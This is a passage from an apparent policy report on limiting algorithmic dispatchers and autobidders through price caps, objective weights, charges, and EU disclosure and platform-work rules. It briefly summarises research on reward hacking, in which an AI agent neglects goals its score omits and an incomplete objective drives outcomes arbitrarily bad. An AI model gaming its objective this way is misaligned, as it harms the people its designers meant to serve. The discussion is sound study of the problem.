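The remaining 20 megawatts can't meet the need, so Cedar fails the test. The other three sellers fail too. Birch's expensive supply still counts towards the total because the test includes all supply that costs up to 150% of the price that would result if all sellers offered at cost. That price is $55 here, so the cut-off is $82.50.

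Cedar would pass if the test removed only Cedar, because the others have 120 megawatts in total. PJM removes three sellers because three could hold back supply together, and the test doesn't require proof that they agreed to. Opponents asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, to end the test. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC upheld it in 2009 but told PJM to change how it treated sellers who failed.

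A plant whose owner fails the test has two offers on file. The seller chooses the market-based offer freely. The cost-based offer can't exceed the plant's operating cost plus a margin of 10% or $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is less. Cedar's operating cost is $50, so its cost-based offer is the $55 in the table. Leaving aside start-up costs, PJM uses whichever offer makes the power cheaper, so it uses the $55 offer instead of the $75 one. Ash and Dogwood supply 80 megawatts, Cedar supplies the last 20, and the price for everyone falls from $75 to $55, which saves buyers $2,000 an hour. Cedar still receives the market price, so if the area needed more power and Birch set the price at $80, Cedar would also get $80.

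PJM does all this without knowing how Cedar's software arrived at $75. It does need to know Cedar's costs, which is fairly easy for a gas plant. For offers above $1,000, PJM calculates a ceiling from the amount of fuel the plant burns and the price of that fuel. A battery's costs are harder to establish, because much of the cost of selling now is the later sale it gives up, and the value of that sale depends on a forecast. To check that cost, a regulator has to assess the autobidder's forecast for the evening ahead, so enforcing the limit now requires understanding the software.

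The results are consistent with the caps working. PJM's independent market monitor judged that its energy market produced competitive results in 2025, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*, but did not judge the same of the auctions that pay plants to be available in future years. Neither finding isolates the effect of the test.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

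The European Union's AI Act seems a natural place for limits on these controllers because it has a high-risk category for critical infrastructure. The category covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Their makers will have to meet rules on areas such as data quality and technical documentation. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027.

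A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The amended Act excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which rests on draft guidelines, classes software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that forecasts electricity demand or optimises a telecoms network for customers' needs. It also excludes a human-supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though the system influences traders and its errors could affect grid stability.

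By this standard, an autobidder or an app that suggests routes would normally fall outside the category. A separate category of the Act, for software that allocates work, may reach some ride-hailing dispatchers. Even a system inside the infrastructure category keeps its commercial objective. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a traffic-light controller that can give some road users priority over others. The Commission includes it because a malfunction could cause crashes, gridlock or delays to ambulances, but the operator decides who gets priority. Limits on prices, pay or bids therefore have to come from rules for particular industries, like those in New York and PJM.

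### Optimising against the limit

A company that maximises profit will meet a limit in whatever way costs it least, which may not be what the regulator intended. New York wanted drivers to spend less time idle, but it measured the time they spent logged in, so the companies reduced that. Limits on price or pay are especially open to this because a company can respond by changing the quantity, as Uber and Lyft did when they cut drivers' access to work. A power company facing a cap could hold back megawatts, so when PJM pays a plant to be available, it requires the plant to offer that capacity to the market. New York's 16-hour rule serves a similar purpose. But PJM lets battery owners meet the requirement by scheduling their batteries themselves, which leaves the autobidder more freedom than a gas plant has.

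But a loose limit changes nothing. If Uber would have paid a driver $32 for the 7.5-mile trip anyway, a minimum of $30.05 has no effect. Uber's *NYC driver benefits* explains that bonuses for trips count towards the minimum, so the company can meet part of it with money it might have spent anyway. In PJM, the cap does not stop a seller with costs of $50 from offering at $55.

But a regulator who sets the limit too low may end up with fewer power plants, or fewer rides. FERC (2016) revised its caps on electricity offers because they could hold prices below the cost of producing power. PJM allows a larger margin to some plants that it caps often, if their income doesn't cover the cost of keeping them available. If such a plant runs under a cap for at least 80% of its hours, it can add a margin of $40 per megawatt-hour to its costs, or 10% if that is more.

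Limits of this kind also fail to produce some benefits. A dispatcher could obey every rule on fares and pay and still send cars through a crowded street when a slightly less profitable assignment would have avoided it. The regulator could add more limits to prevent this, but it would have to think of each one in advance.

Supporters reply that regulators can revise limits as evidence comes in, and the record partly supports them. New York closed the loophole. In July 2025, weeks after voting to set a rate for miles outside the city, it proposed a correction to that rate, as the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *TLC Proposed Further Amendment of Rules re Minimum Pay* (2025) shows. PJM tightened its rules in May 2026, so plants it schedules before the day-ahead market can now run only on their cost-based offers.

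The weakness of the reply is that rule changes are slow. The first lockouts came in 2019, the year the pay rule took effect, and the city did not change the formula until 2025. The taxi commissioner promised tighter rules in July 2024, but new rates took another year, while the companies could lock a driver out mid-shift. PJM avoids some of this delay because its software repeats the test as grid conditions change. New York's old formula also updated automatically, once a year, but it relied on a number that the companies could raise by logging drivers out.

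## The case for changing what the controller optimises

In an invented example, a dispatcher that obeys every limit on fares and pay can serve a request with car A or car B. Car A would earn the company £4.00 and delay other people on the road by six minutes in total. Car B would earn £3.90 and delay them by one minute. If the dispatcher maximises profit, it sends car A, which earns the company an extra 10p but delays other people by five more minutes. If it counted each minute of delay as a 20p cost, car A would score £2.80 and car B £3.70, so it would send car B.

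People who want to change the objective argue that nothing else will fix decisions like this one. A dispatcher makes millions of them, and the harm from each is too small for a regulator to notice. Better software alone doesn't help, because it is only better at finding the extra 10p.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general version of this argument. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom to an AI agent whose designers score only some of the things they want from it. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several goals with diminishing returns, and it puts too little into the goals that the score omits. Suppose two goals matter equally, the score covers one of them, and the agent's behaviour depends half on the score and half on what its designers really want. If results grow with the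 square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored goal and 20% into the other, when an even split would be best. If its behaviour depended on the score alone, as it does for a dispatcher that follows only its formula, the other goal would get no effort.

### A weight, a constraint or a charge

An external cost can enter the calculation in three ways. The operator can subtract the cost *E* from the objective, multiplied by a weight *w*. It can keep profit as the objective and add a constraint that *E* must not exceed some limit *Ē*. Or a public authority can charge the operator an amount *c* for each unit of harm, which changes what counts as profit:

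$$\text{weight: } \max\,(\Pi - wE) \qquad \text{constraint: } \max\,\Pi \ \text{ with } E \le \bar{E} \qquad \text{charge: } \max\,(\Pi - cE)$$

Suppose a dispatcher can send cars down a residential street to save time. The company gains £10 from the first such trip in an hour, £9 from the second, and so on down to £1 from the tenth. Each trip costs the residents £4.50 in noise and delay. A dispatcher that ignores the residents makes all ten trips, which bring the company £55 and cost the residents £45. The best number is six, because the seventh trip gains the company only £4, less than it costs the residents. Six trips bring the company £45 and cost the residents £27, so cutting the number from ten to six raises public welfare from £10 an hour to £18.

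The operator's software will stop at six trips if its objective subtracts the residents' full cost, if a constraint allows only six, or if the city charges £4.50 a trip. The constraint works like a price because it makes the operator give up profitable trips. The mathematics of constrained optimisation gives this price a name, the Lagrange multiplier. To solve the constrained problem, one maximises

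$$\Pi - \lambda\,(E - \bar{E})$$

and chooses the multiplier *λ* so that the limit holds. At the solution, *λ* equals the extra profit the operator would make if the limit were one unit looser. With a limit of six trips, a seventh would add £4 and losing the sixth would cost £5, so any charge between £4 and £5 would have the same effect as the limit. If the limit were twelve trips, it would not bind and its multiplier would be zero.

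The three methods differ in who gets the money. Under the charge, the city collects £27 and the company keeps £18. Under the constraint or the weight, the company keeps all £45, and the residents still put up with six cars an hour.

The charge and the constraint also differ when conditions change. On a busy evening, each trip might be worth £4 more to the company. The charge would then allow ten trips, while the constraint would still allow only six. The charge gives the better result if each extra car still does £4.50 of harm, but the constraint is better if a seventh car would block the street for ambulances.

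*A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a controller for an electric ride-hailing fleet. The controller's objective includes weights on customers' waiting time and on dropped orders. The power that charging cars draw from the local grid has a hard limit, because exceeding it once can cut off the supply. A neural network proposes what each car should do, and a conventional optimiser then looks for the closest plan that respects the limit. In simulations based on New York taxi data, the fleet never exceeded the limit. Nguyen and colleagues warn that training methods which add a penalty for breaking a limit satisfy it only on average. The equivalence between constraints and penalties is therefore less useful where a single breach does serious damage.

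### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of what a charge can achieve goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers can take a wide road or a narrow road into a city. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half use it and 60 if all do.

As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one is faster. Drivers therefore keep switching until they are all on the narrow road and the trip takes 60 minutes. This is a user equilibrium, a pattern of traffic in which no driver can save time by changing route. The system optimum is the pattern that minimises everyone's total travel time. If a share *x* of drivers takes the narrow road, the average time is

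$$60x^2 + 60(1-x)$$

which is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45.

Drivers don't reach this split by themselves because each of them ignores the delay to the others. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, a textbook, give the general formula. When *x* drivers use a road with travel time *t(x)*, the full cost of one more driver is

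$$t(x) + x\,t'(x)$$

The first term is the driver's own time and the second is the delay to everyone else. A toll equal to the delay makes the driver take it into account. On the narrow road, at the best split, the toll is ½ × 60, or 30 minutes' worth of money. A driver's time and toll on the narrow road together then equal 60*x* + 30, which matches the wide road's 60 only when half the drivers take the narrow road. A constraint would work too. If the city issued permits for half the drivers to use the narrow road, each permit would be worth 30 minutes, since it saves that much time.

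The toll alone makes no driver better off. Drivers on the narrow road travel for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, while the rest still travel for 60. The city collects the entire gain as toll revenue, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver, so drivers benefit only if the city returns the money or spends it on something they value.

A navigation app could produce the same split without a toll by minimising total travel time. But it would have to send half its users on a road that takes twice as long, and they might switch to another app. Cheng and Jiang (2026) show in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* that the extra time can be much smaller on a longer route. Scaled to an hour's drive, their example has ten stages, each with a wide road that takes 6 minutes and a narrow road that takes 6 minutes times the share of drivers on it.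 If everyone takes the narrow roads, the trip lasts 60 minutes. If each driver takes the wide road once, with a tenth of drivers doing so at each stage, the narrow roads take 5.4 minutes each and the trip takes 54.6. A driver who ignored the app and stayed on the narrow roads would need 54 minutes, so following its advice takes about 1% longer, but the trip is still 9% shorter than before. A later section covers a rerouting experiment run by Google.

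### How much selfish routing can cost

In Pigou's example, selfish choice makes the average trip 60/45, or 4/3, as long as it needs to be. Boyles and colleagues prove that this is the worst possible ratio on any road network with linear delays. The result assumes that:

- the travel time on each road is *a* + *bx*, where *a* and *b* are not negative and *x* is the traffic on that road alone
- the number of trips between each pair of places is fixed
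- each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and takes the fastest route

The proof is short. Let *x* be the traffic on a road at user equilibrium and *y* the traffic at the system optimum. If travel times stayed at their equilibrium levels, no rerouting could reduce the total, because everyone is already on a fastest route. Adding up over all roads,

$$\sum t(x)\,x \;\le\; \sum t(x)\,y \;=\; \sum t(y)\,y + \sum [t(x)-t(y)]\,y$$

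With linear delays, the last term for each road is *b(x − y)y*. This is largest when *y* is half of *x*, where it equals *bx²*/4, so it is never more than a quarter of *t(x)x*. The total time at equilibrium therefore exceeds the optimal total by at most a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

Real traffic slows down more sharply than this as roads fill up, which raises the maximum ratio to about 1.6 if delays grow with the square of traffic and 1.9 if they grow with the cube. The ratio has no upper limit if the delay becomes infinite as a road reaches capacity.

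But actual networks seem to be far from the worst case. In *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing*, Paul, Williams and colleagues (2026) calculated ratios between 1.014 and 1.094 for models of eight real road networks at ordinary demand, and no more than 1.20 when they changed the demand. At ordinary demand, even perfect tolls would therefore cut total travel time by only about 1% to 9%, compared with Pigou's 25%. These figures leave out pollution and any benefit from people making fewer trips.

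Tolls also depend on accurate information. A toll that is right for ordinary traffic may be wrong when demand changes, and the authority may not find out in time to adjust it. Paul and colleagues propose a fixed extra toll on bottleneck roads. In their tests, the extra toll kept traffic on those roads up to 29% closer to the optimum and changed the worst-case cost by less than 0.25%.

### A fleet that must cover quiet districts

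Ride-hailing companies tend to move idle cars to where they expect requests, which can leave quiet districts with few cars. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, trained a controller with a constraint against this. Its objective is to match as many cars as possible with passengers, while keeping free cars close to where the demand is. The constraint sets a minimum for the entropy of the available cars, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

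$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p_i* is the share of available cars in zone *i*. Entropy is highest when every zone has the same number of available cars. Jusup and colleagues divided central Shenzhen into zones about 550 metres wide, of which 471 were usable, and tried minimums of up to 85% of the highest possible entropy. A minimum of 50% is weaker than it sounds, because cars spread evenly over just 22 zones would satisfy it.

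They trained the controller in a simulator based on five weeks of taxi records from 2016. The simulator runs from 4 pm to 10 pm in steps of 20 minutes. The method treats the fleet as a density spread over the map, which is much simpler than tracking 18,000 separate cars. One neural network estimates the chance that a car in each place will find a passenger, and another uses those estimates to decide where cars should move. After each simulated evening, the software updates the estimates and then improves the decisions. To enforce the constraint, Jusup and colleagues add a term to the objective:

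$$\lambda \log(\text{entropy} - \text{minimum})$$

This term falls towards minus infinity as the fleet approaches the minimum, so the controller learns to keep the fleet well above it. The constraint is now part of the objective, weighted by *λ*.

Raising the minimum from zero to 50% reduced utilisation, the share of cars matched with a passenger, by less than 5% in the best case. Stricter constraints reduced it further. The controller trained for 50% also met the 85% minimum in tests, so it provided better coverage than its constraint required. Spreading the cars out also helped the fleet handle unexpected demand. When the simulation added 1,300 requests in a normally quiet corner of the city, the constrained controllers served 70% to 85% of them, compared with only 30% to 40% when the cars were not repositioned. A learned controller without the constraint served the smallest share.

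Coverage may cost more in other cities. Demand in central Shenzhen is well balanced, so about 70% of cars found passengers even when the controller didn't move any. The simulation also assumes that drivers obey every instruction. A real driver who isn't paid for empty miles might refuse to go to a quiet district, or might go and bear the cost of the guarantee. Because the constraint applies to the city as a whole, it does not guarantee a car in any particular district. Jusup and colleagues recommend local constraints as a next step.

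### Who chooses the weights

Jusup and colleagues set *λ* to 1 to put coverage and efficiency on a similar numerical scale. They know of no general method for choosing it. With the 50% minimum, raising *λ* from 1 to 100 cut the controller's efficiency score from 0.61 to 0.24. In a commercial fleet, the engineer who sets *λ* could be deciding how much service a poor suburb gets.

An economist might set the weights by what people would pay to avoid each harm. Suppose a dispatcher can delay ten people in a rich district by one minute, or twenty people in a poor one. If the rich would pay 50p each to avoid the delay and the poor 20p, delaying the rich costs £5 and delaying the poor costs £4, so the dispatcher delays the twenty. If it counted everyone's minutes equally, it would delay the ten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on work by the economists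 Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that no calculation from individual preferences alone can settle such questions, and that a society has to judge collectively which values to pursue.

Leaving a harm out of what the controller optimises gives that harm a weight of zero. People who disagree about whether a minute's delay to a bus passenger should count as 10p or 30p can still agree that it should count for something. A charge has the advantage that a council can set it in public and change it after an election, whereas a company sets the weights in its software privately and few people will ever see them.

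### What a written objective leaves out

Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Phone location data can show how much a dispatcher slows down traffic on a main road, but not how much noise or danger its cars bring to a side street. If the objective includes only the traffic delay, the dispatcher can improve its score by moving cars from the main road to the side street, where there is little traffic to slow down. The score improves even if the residents lose more than the other drivers gain.

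Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on Holmström and Milgrom's example of teachers. A school that pays teachers for test scores encourages them to spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same logic, it can be better to give a measurable harm less weight than it deserves, or none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective for long enough, in a world with limited resources, makes the overall outcome arbitrarily bad.

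This still leaves room for adding external costs to the objective, and it helps show where doing so is safest. Cutting the miles cars drive empty reduces delay, noise and exhaust fumes together, so measuring one captures some of the benefit of the others. Rerouting is riskier because it moves harm elsewhere, possibly to a place where nobody is measuring it.

Adding more terms to the objective can't solve the problem completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a written objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify what should happen in every situation, and economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can almost never write one. They can't foresee everything, thinking through unlikely cases takes too much effort, and some provisions depend on facts that no court could verify. Designers of an objective face similar obstacles. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve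 LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models.

Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because people fill in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of someone hired to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract pays only for boxes. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or getting a bad reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Similarly, an AI dispatcher whose objective covers only fares and traffic delay has no reason to avoid a street where a funeral is taking place.

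Supporters of changing the objective can borrow methods that people use to cope with incomplete contracts. One is to plan for revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the objective over time can lead to better results, and a city could review a congestion charge every year. The city would need the operator's data for each review, as it would to set the original charge. Another method is to let a court or regulator fill gaps afterwards, for example by making the company compensate the mourners. That gives the company a reason to prevent the next case, but only if someone can trace the traffic to its dispatcher.

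Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. For software that tags photographs on a social network, these might include advertising revenue and bad publicity. For a dispatcher, such a reward would mostly measure the company's own interests better. The harm to residents would count only if it led to lost customers or a newspaper story.

A more ambitious proposal is to build systems that can recognise and follow a community's norms as they change. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that no one can collect all of a society's values and fix them in software in advance. It recommends AI agents that can detect social disapproval, work out which behaviour caused it and act differently next time. A dispatcher with this ability might send fewer cars down a street after residents objected. But the dispatcher would respond most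 to the people who complain most, and residents who don't know a dispatcher is sending the cars would have no reason to complain to the company.

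## The case for giving affected people access and a say

In an invented example, a ride-hailing company can run its dispatcher in two equally profitable ways. If it sends the nearest free car to each request, passengers wait four minutes on average and drivers earn between £9 and £21 an hour, depending on where their last trip ended. If it favours the driver who has waited longest, passengers wait five minutes and drivers earn between £13 and £17.

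Data can't settle how much a minute of a passenger's time matters compared with a steadier income for drivers, so someone has to decide. New York's taxi commission makes such decisions through public rulemaking, where anyone can object. A platform's engineers can make them by changing a weight in the controller's objective, and in most of the world they don't have to tell anyone. Supporters of access argue that choosing an objective is a political act, and that the people who live with the results should be able to see the objective, challenge decisions and bargain over the rules. They can add that competition, outside limits and charges all depend on the same information.

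*The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the TUC, presents the accounts of 11 platform workers. Vladimir, who has driven for Uber in London since 2016, could at first work out his pay in a spreadsheet from the miles and minutes of each trip. He can't now, because fares and commission both vary. He says that when he disputes a payment and sends screenshots, Uber always replies that the payment matches the time and distance, and closes the case. The accounts show why a right to complain is of little use to someone who has no formula for checking the payment, although 11 accounts chosen by a union federation can't show how common the problem is.

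### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The broadest attempt to create such rights is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also regulates the software, and most of its rules on data and decisions also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

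Platforms must disclose how their systems work to three groups:

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker | A short account of the systems that directly affect them, with full details on request | By the first working day, before changes to working conditions, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Full details of all relevant systems | Before a system comes into use, before changes to working conditions, and on request |
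| National authorities | Full details of all relevant systems | On request |

For software that makes or supports decisions, the details a platform must disclose include the kinds of decision and data, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. If dispatch software sends fewer offers to drivers who often decline them, the platform must tell them. It must also give its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment.

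The list does not include the objective. The directive requires platforms to state the aim of systems that monitor workers, but not of systems that assign trips or set pay. A company could truthfully list distance, location and acceptance rate as its main parameters without revealing that it combines them to maximise its own revenue. This is an odd gap for anyone who supports the directive because they think the objective is a political choice. The "relative importance" of a parameter is also harder to state for a neural network like DiDi's GenMatch than for a score with three weights.

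Platforms are banned outright from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while workers are not working or offering to work, or to predict whether workers will join a union or go on strike.

The rules require a human to make the most serious decisions, those to restrict, suspend or close an account. The software can still assign trips and set pay by itself, but the platform must employ people with the authority to override it and may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

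Workers can demand an explanation of any decision that the software made or supported, and talk to a contact person about it. For a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can't. These rights to explanation and review don't apply to people who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms.

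Mistakes seem common enough for review to matter. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The directive gives workers less power over the rules themselves. A platform has to consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes one. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. But consultation only means an exchange of views, so the platform can go ahead even if the representatives object. Representatives of self-employed drivers have no right to consultation, though they can obtain information to protect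 drivers' personal data.

Enforcement looks stronger on paper. The maximum fine for breaching the data rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for serious breaches of EU data protection law. Unions can bring or support cases for several workers at once, and courts can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence.

### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The next day, Stawiska (2026) reported on the news site EUobserver, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that all but four had missed the deadline. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet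 and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had met it, leaving out Lithuania, and said that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

On deadline day, The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported a European Commission statement that gave no count of its own. The statement urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". If they don't, the Commission can take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistleblower directive late.

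The delay matters to drivers because a directive binds governments, so a driver generally can't sue a private company under it until a national law implements it. Stawiska also reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, although the directive says that implementing it does not justify reducing protection.

A national law may not be enough either. In 2021, Spain introduced rules on algorithmic transparency and employment status for food couriers. According to EUobserver, some companies changed their practices, but the largest, Glovo, kept using self-employed riders. The law requires companies to give information about their algorithms to works councils, which represent employees, so a company that treats its riders as self-employed can avoid disclosing it.

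### The Amsterdam judgments

Drivers already have some of these rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. They can legally demand a copy of the data an organisation holds on them, which is called a subject access request. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision that significantly affects them. With some exceptions, the GDPR bars companies from making such decisions without any human involvement.

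Drivers from Britain and Portugal tested these rights against Uber and the Indian company Ola in Amsterdam, where both companies had European subsidiaries. They had support from the British App Drivers and Couriers Union and from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. Some asked for the data and profiles the companies held on them, and for an explanation of how the software assigned trips and set pay. Others had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud and wanted to know why.

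A district court rejected most of the demands for explanation in 2021. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers in three judgments. It found that assigning trips and setting prices affected drivers' income enough to count as significant automated decisions, so Uber had to explain the main factors and how it used them. Ola had to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and a score for the probability of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the fraud cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. Both companies said an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything, but it did not make them hand over their code.

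In October 2023, after the drivers had won, the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained two of the dismissals and ordered it to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties. The judgments concerned only explanation, so Uber could comply in full without changing how it assigned trips or set pay.

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) records. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some for low ratings, with no human involved.

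Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) dates the deactivations to 2018–2022. A driver who lost an account in 2018 therefore waited eight years for a ruling, and the fine goes to the state rather than to the driver. Uber said it would appeal and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

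### Who can question an autobidder

Bill-payers have no comparable right to question the software that bids in electricity markets. Under the EU's regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency, known as REMIT, the regulator does so on the public's behalf. A 2024 revision added duties for algorithmic trading, which it defines as trading in which a computer sets details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. This definition covers a typical autobidder but not software that only passes on orders a person has already written.

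A company that trades this way has to notify its national energy regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The duty falls on the market participant, even if another firm wrote the software. The national regulator can then ask, once or regularly, for:

- a description of the company's algorithmic trading strategies
- the parameters and limits that apply to the trading system
- its main compliance and risk controls
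- details of how the company tested the system

The company must keep records good enough for the regulator to check that it is complying. It also needs controls to stop the system from sending erroneous orders or disrupting the market.

These rules come closer than the Platform Work Directive to requiring disclosure of the objective, because it is hard to describe a trading strategy without saying what it is for. But the regulator receives the information in confidence, so a household that pays more because a battery held back power learns nothing from it. The new controls also mostly address malfunctions. An autobidder that raises prices as its owner intended could pass every reliability test, although REMIT separately bans market manipulation.

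### A logbook for the objective

A one-off disclosure goes out of date when software keeps learning and its operator keeps adjusting it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a report that designers add to whenever they change the system. A reward report records what a learning system optimises and why its designers chose that goal. It also lists the people the system affects, the measures the designers watch but don't optimise, and known ways the system could fail. The designers state in advance what would make them review it. The paper includes sample reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

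For example, an entry for a ride-hailing dispatcher might record that on 1 March the company raised the weight on platform revenue from zero to 0.2, expected no effect on drivers' hourly pay, and would reverse the change if pay fell by more than 3%. Drivers would then know what had changed and when, and could hold the company to its prediction. With only a list of parameters, they might never notice the change, because the software could be using the same data as before.

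The company would write its own reward report. It could leave out an awkward change or describe it vaguely, and an outsider would need the code or the trip records to find out. The report also gives nobody a vote on the weight.

### Letting people write the rule

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues went further and let the affected people build the allocation rule. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations that need it. The charity's staff chose a recipient for each donation by weighing factors such as the length of the drive, local poverty and how recently each organisation had received food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff saw these trade-offs differently.

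Each participant answered a series of questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and software fitted a model to the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then chose whichever of the two represented them better. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which a recipient scores more points the higher it comes in each ranking.

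In an invented example with three models and three recipients, first place earns two points and second place earns one:

| Model of | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer | Pantry | Shelter | School |
| A recipient | School | Shelter | Pantry |
| A staff member | Shelter | School | Pantry |

The shelter gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, the school 3 and the pantry 2. The shelter wins because everyone ranks it first or second. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave nearly half the weight to the charity's staff. A person still made the final choice after seeing the top recommendations.

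Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs. The combined rule also distributed food more fairly than the charity's past decisions had, by the researchers' measures. Building the rule exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making those decisions.

This is good evidence that people with no technical training can help to write an allocation rule. But the charity had no profit to protect and had agreed to take part. A ride-hailing company would give up some control over its revenue, and it has no reason to do that unless a law or a union forces it to. The method also doesn't specify who gets a vote. A dispatcher run this way would need to give votes to passengers and to residents of the streets its cars use, and neither group has any rights under the Platform Work Directive.

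### Secrets and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would let competitors copy improvements to their systems, such as better matching, and so reduce the incentive to invest in them. This is a fair concern about source code, training data and tuned weights, but a much weaker reason to hide the objective. DiDi's engineers have published the formulas behind its dispatcher, so the company evidently did not expect publication to do it serious harm.

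Courts can also examine a trade secret without making it public. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a customer in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice added that a complex formula alone would not count as an explanation.

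Gaming is a harder problem. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together just before flights landed. The apparent shortage caused the software to raise fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on to collect the higher fares. They had worked out the rule without any disclosure, but publishing more rules would make such tricks easier, and passengers would pay higher fares as a result. In electricity, the competing companies have their own software, and a later section describes a disclosure reform that made their bids move together.

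The risk depends on what the operator reveals. A fraudster who knows that the software flags the fifth cancelled trip in a day will stop at four, but a driver who learns that distance counts twice as much as waiting time can do little except move closer to passengers, which is what the platform wants. So it makes sense for the operator to publish objectives and main weights but show exact fraud thresholds only to a regulator or the representatives' expert.

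### One driver's data and everyone's pay

Individual rights are poorly suited to harms that appear only across a whole workforce. In the earlier invented example, twenty extra drivers joined the evening shift and took £225 of trips from those already working. Even if every driver obtained a complete record of their own trips and a truthful explanation of each offer, none of them would discover the loss.

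Pay cuts are also hard to see from one car. Suppose a driver who averages £15 an hour typically sees this vary by about £3 from week to week. If the platform cuts pay by 5%, or 75p an hour, the change will be lost among the good and bad weeks. The random variation in an average across *n* drivers is much smaller:

$$\frac{£3}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{£3}{\sqrt{400}} = £0.15 \quad \text{for 400 drivers}$$

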